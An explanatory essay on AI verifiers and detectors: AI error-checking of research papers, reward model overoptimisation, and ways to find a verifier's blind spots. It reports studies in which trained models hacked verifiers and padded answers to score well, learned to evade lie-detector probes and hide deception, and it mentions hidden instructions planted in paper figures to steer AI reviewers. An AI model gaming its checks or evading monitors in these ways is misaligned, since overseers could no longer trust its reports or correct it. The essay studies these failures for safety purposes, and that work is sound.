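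Results from earlier in 2025 had been far worse. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Four runs of o3 found about twice as many errors as one run, but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of them.

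The scoring rules probably account for some of the gap between 6.1% and 83.2%. SPOT counts every alarm that is not on its list as false, even if it is correct. o3's recall and precision on SPOT imply that it raised roughly four alarms per paper, about as many as the GPT-5 checker did. Son and colleagues, citing case studies with experts, write that further real errors were very unlikely. But Bianchi and colleagues later confirmed an average of more than four errors per paper, although their sample came from a different field. The precision measured on SPOT may therefore be too low, but counting correct alarms as false does not affect recall.

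Recall has improved since then, at least for known types of error. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on economic evaluations of public policy, using a codebook of error types called CRED. Eighteen months before their study, the best recall was about 30%, with the first reasoning models. It rose to about five in six by February 2026 and 99% in July, with OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol.

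The 99% recall applies to papers with a single known error, and recall fell when a paper had more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, so their results do not show how many false alarms come with 99% recall. They also found the checkers' confidence scores too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip.

A test on clinical research gave similar results, according to the Russian science site N + 1. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that 15 models found between 53% and 99% of methodological errors on average, compared with about 27% for the 607 reviewers in an earlier study. The models might have seen the test papers in training, so the researchers also tested them on trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Claude Opus 5.5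 did best. Two other Anthropic models judged the answers, which might have favoured Opus, though they used a fixed answer key.

Models did much worse when asked for an ordinary peer review. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The four models tested found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Much of the difference may be because a peer reviewer has to decide what to look for, while the other two tests dealt with a defined set of error types. However, the tests also used different models.

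Hamroun's models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles. One model did so for every article, so an editor learns nothing from its recommendation. Hamroun treats these recommendations as a sign of too many false alarms. That is reasonable for the recommendations, but individual criticisms may still have been correct, because published papers contain errors.

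### Audits that other people can and cannot check

Several researchers have used newer models to look for errors in their own fields. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026). It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed them all. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a section with a calculation he had doubted for some time. Five true alarms are encouraging but not much evidence, since a checker whose alarms are right 55% of the time would get five in a row right about one time in twenty.

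In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the audit behind the claim screened about 50,000 papers only for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers.

Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the alarms about papers he knew. The first concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error. He had little reason to defend the paper, because he had co-written another that criticised the same claim. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own. A few examples cannot show how many, but they do show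 that some alarms involve questions on which experts can reasonably disagree, such as whether a simulation "matches" the data. Bianchi and colleagues looked for errors that have a right answer, such as wrong sums.

Another audit gave outsiders even less to check. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, describes an anonymous post whose author had two AI agents repeat an analysis by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and a third check the results. The author reported several problems but shared no data or code. Zucman called the post, and especially its promotion by the economist Tyler Cowen, a hit job. Without the code, readers could not easily tell whether the economists or the agents had made the mistakes, and the dispute turned to people's motives instead.

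Economics journals have long required authors to publish their data and code, which makes a better audit possible because anyone with the same files can repeat a calculation and see whether the numbers differ. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 articles from five leading journals. The model flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

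A discrepancy may be tiny, or may come from the model misunderstanding the code. An alarm raised for 78% of articles also does little to identify which ones are wrong. The model ran another test on 1,908 articles, and in 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A reader can repeat this test and decide whether the conclusion is too fragile, though such a change does not mean that the article contains errors.

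Running code also helps AI agents check their own work. In the first laboratory of the experiment that Maier describes, the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims 32 times before publishing their studies, and 20 of them did so at least once. Maier calls the agents reliable checkers when they run the code.

### How people respond to alarms

People with access to a machine checker do not always find more errors. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, published in *PNAS* in June 2026, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce published social science results and find coding errors. Some worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to it.

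Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and AI-assisted teams 91%, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. The teams led by ChatGPT reproduced only 37% and found fewer errors of every kind. Brodeur and colleagues consider this result a lower bound on what AI can do, and newer systems that run code themselves would presumably do much better.

The assisted teams may have found fewer major errors because they over-trusted ChatGPT and stopped looking once it had found nothing wrong. But using ChatGPT also takes time they could have spent reading the code, and it may have drawn their attention to minor problems. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that gives people true alarms, false alarms and no alarms on the same code, then records what they do.

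Trusting a lack of alarms is especially risky when an author wants to avoid triggering one. Torres cites cases, reported by Retraction Watch, in which published figures contained hidden instructions that could steer AI reviewers.

People may also trust AI reviews because the reviews are good overall. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the experts' reviews unusually good. But an excellent review can still contain a false criticism, and an editor who has learned to trust the reviewer may pass that criticism on to the authors without checking it.

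The opposite mistake is to dismiss an alarm because an expert disagrees with it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from long research reports written by AI agents. Unaided, the specialists were right on only 60.8% of the claims with known answers. If they were equally accurate on true and false claims, an alarm with a 50% chance of being true would have a 61% chance if a specialist agreed with it and a 39% chance if the specialist disagreed.

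*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the same study, attributes the low accuracy to the difficulty of the task, which can require reading long documents and comparing several sources. The researchers decided that when a verifier disagrees with an expert's label, someone should re-examine the label before counting the disagreement as the verifier's error. This can correct mistakes that experts would otherwise never notice. It could also introduce new ones if reviewers give in to a persuasive argument, so they should judge the label against the source documents and not by the argument's persuasiveness.

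False alarms encourage people to dismiss true ones. Staff at the bank in the first example would soon learn that 84% of alarms are false. If they ignored every alarm, they would usually be right, but they would miss every fake. A 16% chance of a fake is far too low to justify accusing a customer of fraud, but it is still 16 times the chance before the alarm.

The bank can avoid both mistakes by using alarms to decide which recordings need a further check. For instance, it could call each flagged customer back on the number it has on file. That would take 590 calls to stop up to 95 frauds, or about six calls per fraud. Blocking the accounts without calling would harm 495 genuine customers. The call works because it does not depend on how the voice sounds, so it can catch even a fake that fools every listener.

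Similarly, if an essay raises an alarm, a university could ask the student for drafts and an explanation of the argument. Drafts are weaker evidence than a call to a known number, because a chatbot can write drafts too, and an honest student may not have kept any.

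## When a trained discriminator can serve as an overseer

A bank could use a synthetic-voice detector to flag suspicious callers, then call each of them back. It could instead let the detector block transfers without human review. A company that makes synthetic voices could go further and train its generator to score well on the same detector. Each step gives the detector more power and changes which errors matter.

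### Four jobs for a verifier

| Job | Result of a false alarm | Result of a missed flaw | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a person | The person wastes time checking it | The person may still find the flaw | Alarms that people can check |
| Choosing what a person examines | The person wastes time checking it | Nobody looks at the flawed output | High recall |
| Blocking outputs | A sound output is lost | The flaw reaches the user | Very few false alarms, and high recall |
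| Supplying the reward in training | The generator learns to avoid something sound | The generator learns to produce the flaw | No pattern of errors that a generator can exploit |

A discriminator that only advises people can raise many false alarms and still be useful, if people can check them with little effort. The flaws it misses do little harm as long as people keep looking for flaws themselves.

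A verifier that chooses what people examine can also have low precision, as the bank's does. But its recall limits what the whole process can catch. If its recall is 95%, one fake in twenty will never reach the staff, however carefully they examine the rest.

Blocking requires a much lower false-positive rate. If one in a thousand of a chatbot's answers is harmful, a verifier with 95% recall must have a false-positive rate below about 0.095% for most of the answers it blocks to be harmful. High recall also provides less protection than it seems to, because users can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 14 attempts has a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

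When a verifier supplies the reward, the model makes a huge number of attempts and training reinforces whatever passes, so the pattern of the verifier's errors can matter more than their number.

### What a discriminator's score means

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) derives what the best possible discriminator does. The method trains a discriminator and a generator against each other, so that the generator learns to produce data the discriminator scores as real.

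Let p(x) be the density of real data at a point x, and q(x) the density of generated data there. If half the examples are real, training the discriminator means choosing its output D(x), a number between 0 and 1, to maximise

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the best output is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

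If an item is three times as common in real data as in generated data, an optimal discriminator gives it a score of 0.75. If the generator matches the real data exactly, every item scores 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator reaches its optimum only when its distribution matches that of the real data.

This formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. Suppose 80% of people answer a question with a popular misconception and 20% answer it correctly. If a generator always gives the correct answer, the best discriminator scores that answer 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 0.17, and scores the misconception 1. The generator can bring every score to 1/2 only by repeating the misconception 80% of the time. This scoring makes sense for detecting machine-written text, but it would be a poor way to judge whether an answer is correct.

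Developers can instead train a discriminator on answers that experts have labelled right or wrong. Its score then estimates the chance that experts would call an answer right, assuming they would call half of all answers right. If the experts all miss the same error, the discriminator will learn to accept it. A real discriminator also only approximates this chance, because it learns from a limited number of examples and, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes, the true densities are unknown in practice.

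### Why a fixed discriminator stops being informative

The best score also depends on q, so it changes whenever the generator does. Suppose people use phrase A 60% of the time and phrase B 40%, while a generator uses A 20% of the time and B 80%. Developers train a discriminator on this data, freeze it, and then train the generator to maximize its score. The generator will learn to use A every time.

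| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen discriminator | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Best discriminator after the generator changes | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The generator has overshot the human rate of 60%, but everything it writes now scores 0.75. The frozen discriminator can't tell the generator's outputs apart, and it rates them as probably human when they are probably not. If the developers had kept updating the discriminator, its score for A would have fallen and pushed the generator back towards B. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) also updates the generator according to how the discriminator would respond over several steps.

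A frozen discriminator can fail even more badly on new kinds of output. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the optimal discriminator gives no value for outputs that have zero probability under both the real data and the original generator, so the original training data does not determine their scores. Further training may lead the generator to produce such outputs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this problem in language models. Their reward models learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained the others on its labels. As they optimised against one of these other models, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain follows the formula

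R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With natural logarithms, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

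More preference data allows more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Once the divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation stops helping and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it would allow about twice the divergence and 41% more gain. The formula fitted the experiments very well, but they too used a large reward model in place of people.

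### Why more candidates do not make a passed answer more reliable

A verifier's errors also matter when nobody trains on its output. Suppose 1% of a model's candidate answers are right, and a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes 95 of the 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so 32% of the 293 answers it passes are right.

Drawing candidates until one passes takes about 34 draws on average, and the answer that passes is still right only 32% of the time. Each draw has a 0.95% chance of giving a right answer that passes and a 1.98% chance of giving a wrong one that passes, and earlier failures do not change that ratio.

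With a limit of N draws, the chance of getting a right answer is 0.32 × (1 − 0.9707^N), where 0.9707 is the chance that a candidate fails. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation. The table compares this chance with the chance when the verifier passes no wrong answers.

| Maximum draws | Chance of a right answer | Chance if no wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
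| 1 | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 31% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 32% | nearly 100% |

With few draws, the imperfect verifier does almost as well as the better one, so a short test can be misleading. The imperfect verifier nearly reaches its ceiling of 32% after about a hundred draws. A second verifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise that ceiling to 96%.

The problem is worse for hard questions, because fewer candidates are right. If only 0.1% were right, an answer that passed would be right less than 5% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programs written by language models of the time. They kept programs that passed a small set of tests, then ran a much larger set on them. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and some of these models could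 not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they also penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

A proof checker avoids this ceiling because it passes essentially no invalid proofs. A model can search for as long as its developers are willing to pay for the compute, and the proof that passes is still valid.

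### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Surprisingly, a verifier whose passed answers are mostly wrong can still supply a good reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified model of training and found that its direction depends on

J = share of right answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass.

If J is positive, training makes the model more accurate, and the verifier's errors only slow the improvement. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs showed the same reversal. In the selection example, J is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. The verifier is useful for training even though it can't certify an individual answer, because training averages over a very large number of answers.

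Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained a model to write Python programs, while randomly reversing the test results for some problems. With results reversed 20% of the time, the final score was within about one point of the score from training without errors, and at 30% it was about two points lower. Losses became large at 40%. They had few runs, so the data are also consistent with a loss of almost three points at 20%.

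These experiments drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, so there was no consistent mistake to exploit. A real verifier is likely to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the 2% of wrong answers that pass in the selection example are all of one type, and that this type always passes. The overall error rates are unchanged, but training would favour this type over right answers, which pass only 95% of the time.

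When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small language model that predicted their results, the model trained with it reached a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Using a larger language model as the verifier gave 0.871. Each verifier had only one run, and the two language models differed in both how many errors they made and which ones, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from consistent mistakes.

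Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, could separate these effects because they had an exact measure of quality. They trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, and a program computed which features of each case mattered. One imperfect verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Its score from the verifier reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact measure instead raised the true score to 0.87. Random errors in reading the explanations only weakened the learning.

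*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree with realistic tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria. The researchers also had three stronger models from different companies judge the answers, but didn't use these judgments in training. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the verifier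 had newly marked as met were rejected by all three judges.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly counted about 10% of all medical criteria as met, compared with 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Over the four training runs, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Error rates on a model's outputs from before training can therefore greatly understate how much a weak verifier will miss once training begins.

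### Training with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether using a lie detector in training can make a model honest. They compiled 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a probe on 5% of them to serve as the detector. For the rest, simulated raters usually preferred the lie unless the detector flagged it. The model could therefore earn the highest reward by telling lies the detector missed.

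Some models became mostly honest, while others learned to lie undetected. The detector's recall and the training settings both made a large difference. Models were more likely to become honest if training kept them close to an honest starting point, or used a fixed set of answers instead of new ones they produced. A model that produces new answers has more chances to find a lie the detector misses, and higher recall leaves fewer such lies to find.

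Cundy and Gleave recommend using such a detector only if its recall is above 90% on the kind of answers it will check. This threshold probably depends on their data, in which every lie directly contradicted information in the prompt.

They also point out that showing human raters a deception alarm is the same procedure if developers then train on the ratings. A company may believe its detector only informs people when it is also shaping the reward. A follow-up, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), found that models can also learn to hide deception in a more realistic coding task, where cheating arises without a direct reward for harmful output.

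Updating the probe during training seems to help. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models directly to lower a probe's score. When they left a harmfulness probe unchanged, the model soon scored low on it while still complying with harmful requests. When they refitted the probes after every update, harmful compliance fell. In a separate experiment with refitted probes, a model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The researchers appear to have chosen the best version of each model using the same 100 questions they report results on, so the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

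New probes could still separate honest from dishonest answers after this training, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had found something similar for toxic language. The 0.98 is encouraging, but it comes from the same kind of staged lies used in training, so it doesn't show that the new probes would catch other lies.

A lower probe score also doesn't guarantee a good answer. One model trained against harmfulness answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a chicken fajita recipe, which it called a "bomb dish". Others often produced garbled text, though answers stayed coherent in the honesty experiment.

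### The case for and against machine overseers

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from their product may take longer than anyone can wait. A proof checker can quickly confirm a proof that took a long search to find. In such cases, a weak verifier can oversee a much stronger generator.

People also can't read everything that machines now produce. OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day in 2025. If a person spent 50 minutes on each, as contractors did in the CriticGPT study, the work would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. Training can require even more judgments. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward a model for making true claims, and notes that grading by a language model can cost much more than running a simple program.

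But checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. The version of Gemini that could solve most Olympiad problems put only half of other models' solutions in the right category. Showing that a large program has no flaws can be harder than writing it.

A misleading answer that gets past a fixed machine verifier once will also probably get past it every time, whereas one that gets past a human reviewer may be caught by the next. Training can produce answers that get past the verifier without anybody intending it.

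Even an accurate verifier may check the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues found that when strong judges followed the list of criteria, they preferred the trained model's answers, but when they judged overall quality, they preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so adding claims was an easy way to score well.

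The case for machine overseers is strongest where a person still makes the decision. For setting training rewards, the usual alternative to machine verifiers is human raters, who accepted up to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Keeping machine verifiers out of training would therefore not stop models from being rewarded for wrong answers, so it seems better to use them under conditions that developers can test.

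### Conditions for delegating oversight

Developers should first know what errors the verifier makes on the current generator's outputs. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, counted how often each verifier gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, and checked whether it tended to score too high or too low. The verifier that later encouraged padding got 21% of these comparisons wrong. This audit and a short trial run together predicted which kind of failure would follow, but not how much damage it would do.

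Such measurements go out of date as the generator changes. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes were sensitive to answer length, and models easily evaded them as their answers grew longer in training. Developers can keep a verifier current by training it alongside the generator, as *V1* (2026) does with a model that both writes programs and judges them. This creates a risk that the model will write empty programs, presumably because they are easy to judge correctly.

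The developers should also set a limit on optimisation before they start. Depending on the job, they can cap the number of candidates, the number of retries after a block, or the KL divergence from the original model. They can't rely on the training reward to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model with the weak verifier did best on a separate benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but its training reward was still near its highest at the end.

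A separate verifier that plays no part in training can reveal this kind of decline. Developers must not use its scores to choose which version of the model to release, or they will be optimising against it too, though only weakly. The separate verifier should also make a different mix of mistakes from the training verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues' two training verifiers came from the same company and made nearly the same mix of mistakes, despite having very different error rates.

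Finally, there must be a way to check whether passed answers are correct. Moya and colleagues proved that no analysis of the training record can show this. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the verifier's decisions. It would look the same whether every passed answer was right or many were wrong, because an answer's correctness never affects what the verifier records.

Checking even some of the passed answers can greatly increase the share of correct answers. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the passed answers against the correct solution and adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely. This share was 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without these checks and 97.2% when they checked every passed answer.

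The digit task had an exact answer key, but nobody has one for a model's lies that researchers did not stage. Investigators can still use a lie detector to decide where to look, but if developers use it as the reward, they will have no reliable way to tell whether the model has become honest or has only learned to get past the detector.

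## How a verifier's own blind spots are found

A verifier has a blind spot if it systematically misses some class of flaws. When people can't see those flaws either, the misses go unnoticed. For example, a bank that calls back every customer whose recording was flagged as fake will learn which alarms were false. But it doesn't call the other customers, so its records don't show how many fakes the detector missed. To find blind spots, researchers have to create situations in which misses become visible.

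### Planted and annotated errors

The most direct method is to plant flaws, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had language models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted from one paper the statements that the study was preregistered and that its authors had reported all their measures. Without these statements, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had taken many measures and reported only the ones that worked. No system raised this question, although one of them made 704 comments on the ten papers.

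Scores like these depend heavily on how hard the planted errors are. Litvak's first set was so easy that it could not separate the systems, and the harder set was made partly by deleting text instead of altering it. Planted errors also need checking. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all. A verifier that caught all 33 valid errors and nothing else would have scored only 83%.

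*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a way to measure false alarms, which Litvak did not do. The AI reviewer gets one unaltered copy of each paper and three copies with four planted errors each. Some alarms on the unaltered copy may be correct, since published papers contain errors of their own, as Bianchi and colleagues found.

Recall on planted errors applies to real papers only if the mix of errors is similar. If a checker catches 90% of wrong calculations and 30% of omissions, its recall is 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If real papers contain four omissions for every wrong calculation, its recall on them is 42%. Litvak considers correcting for this by dividing the number of errors found of each type by the recall for that type. For example, if a checker catches only 10% of omissions and finds 5, there are probably about 50. But the correction fails for the worst blind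 spots, the types of error that the checker never catches.

Collections of annotated errors, such as *FindTheFlaws*, can include natural mistakes. Language models made the errors in its medical solutions on their own, while models or experts inserted many of the others. Recchia and colleagues scored separately whether a verifier recognised that a solution was flawed and whether it identified the error. A verifier may reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, which makes its recall look better than it is. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at identifying what was wrong with them.

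One test used arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a program was correct but were wrong about the program's actual errors. The best model explained what was wrong with the argument 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time. On a broader set that included arguments with the wrong verdict, the figures were 77% and 60%. A correct conclusion seems to make bad reasoning harder for both people and models to spot, though the experts' low score suggests that some of these cases were ambiguous.

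### Generators left out of training

Developers of a discriminator often worry most about generators that did not exist when they trained it. They can simulate this case by training it on the output of all available generators except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each generator. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports such a test for seven programs that animate a face to make it appear to speak. Its detector looks for the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in real skin. The table gives the detector's AUROC for four of the programs.

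| Generator | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Real3DPortrait | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| EDTalk | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| FLOAT | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| IP-LAP | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Real3DPortrait was the easiest generator to detect when the training data included it, but detection accuracy fell the most when it was left out. It probably leaves a strong trace that the other generators do not share. FLOAT was harder to detect, but leaving it out barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy on familiar generators is therefore a poor guide to which new ones will be hard to detect.

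Averages can hide a blind spot of this kind. The text detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) had an average accuracy of about 84% on three models it had not trained on, but its accuracy was 89% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 69% on GPT-5. It flagged under 1% of the human texts, so if half the texts in the test were human, it must have missed about 60% of the GPT-5 texts.

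Leaving a generator out of the training data realistically simulates a new one only if no close relative stays in. *Echoes* (2026) describes a test with synthetic music from 12 providers. Leaving out a provider raised the equal error rate by only 2 to 3 points for three of them, including Suno, but by 10 to 11 points for four others. Traces carried over well within some families of generators and poorly between others. A stricter test would therefore leave out a whole family.

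The genuine examples need to vary too. In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on more than 150 speech synthesizers and nine types of genuine speech. They point out that pooling all the clips gives the most weight to the synthesizers with the most samples. For example, a detector that misses 1% of 9,000 clips from one synthesizer and 40% of 1,000 clips from another misses only about 5% of the pooled clips.

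Fixing one blind spot in a detector can create another. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) examines FOICE, a system that generates a voice from a picture of a face. Existing detectors failed to catch these voices. Further training on FOICE's output fixed this quickly, but often made the detectors worse at catching fakes made by other unfamiliar methods. Developers therefore need to repeat their earlier tests after every fix.

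### Changing one feature at a time

A test with a left-out generator can show that a detector fails without showing why. To find the reason, researchers can change one suspected feature and keep everything else the same. If the verdict changes but the flaw has not, the verifier was relying on that feature. Researchers exposed the silence shortcut this way.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) applies the idea to text by varying the model writing the answers and the source of the questions separately. The classifier RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT's answers, had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on answers by five other models to the same kind of question. The AUROC of another classifier, DeBERTa, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on questions from a different collection, whichever model had written the answers. If the researchers had changed both at once, they might have attributed this drop to the new models.

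The same method can separate flaws a verifier cannot recognise from flaws it does not look for. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two fairly old models reviewed manuscripts with 145 planted errors. Telling the models to verify the content raised the share they caught from 12.1% to 22.2%, so they could recognise many errors that they had not reported in an ordinary review. Including the manuscripts' figures made the models catch fewer errors. Claims that reversed the direction of a trend look more like a real blind spot, because neither model caught any of them with the ordinary prompt, with or without figures.

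This method works only if somebody suspects the right feature. It is also hard to change one feature without changing others. Trimming silence, for example, also removes background noise.

### What a test with no errors establishes

Sometimes a test finds no errors at all. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human texts, the chance that it flags none of n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

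p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. For the two detectors that flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, the limit is 0.6%.

The limit is higher if the passages are not independent. The 495 passages came from 99 writers, or five each on average, and a detector that mistakes one passage for machine text may well mistake others by the same writer. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of independent passages that k passages by one writer are worth:

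k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the correlation between errors on that writer's passages. If φ is 0.25, five passages are worth 2.5. The whole test is then worth about 250 passages, and the limit rises to 1.2%. If the detector always treats a writer's passages alike, the test is worth only 99, and the limit is 3%. At that rate, if 1% of essays were machine-written and the detector caught them all, three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

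A test with no errors can't be used to estimate φ, because it can't show whether errors cluster. Testing one passage from each of many writers avoids the problem. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 writers with no false alarms, and the result would still apply only to writers like those in the sample.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

The flaws that two verifiers find can be used to estimate how many both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biologists, who mark and release some animals and later count how many in a second catch carry marks. Software engineers have used it since the 1990s to decide whether a document needs another inspection.

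Suppose one verifier finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first verifier found 20 of the second one's 30, so its recall seems to be two-thirds. If 40 flaws are two-thirds of the total, the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Between them, the verifiers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about 10 should remain.

This estimate assumes that the verifiers miss flaws independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the document also contained 40 omissions that neither verifier could detect, their lists and the estimate of 60 would stay the same, but the true total would be 100. The estimate can also be too low when some flaws are just hard to detect. If half of 100 flaws are easy, with an 80% chance of detection by each verifier, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, each verifier will find about 45. About 32 or 33 flaws will be on both lists, which gives an estimate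 of about 62.

Real reviews show the same bias. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula estimates 102 errors in total, which would mean that both models missed 17, but they missed 65. Song matched the reviews to the planted errors with a program that nobody audited, so a model may have reported some of those 65.

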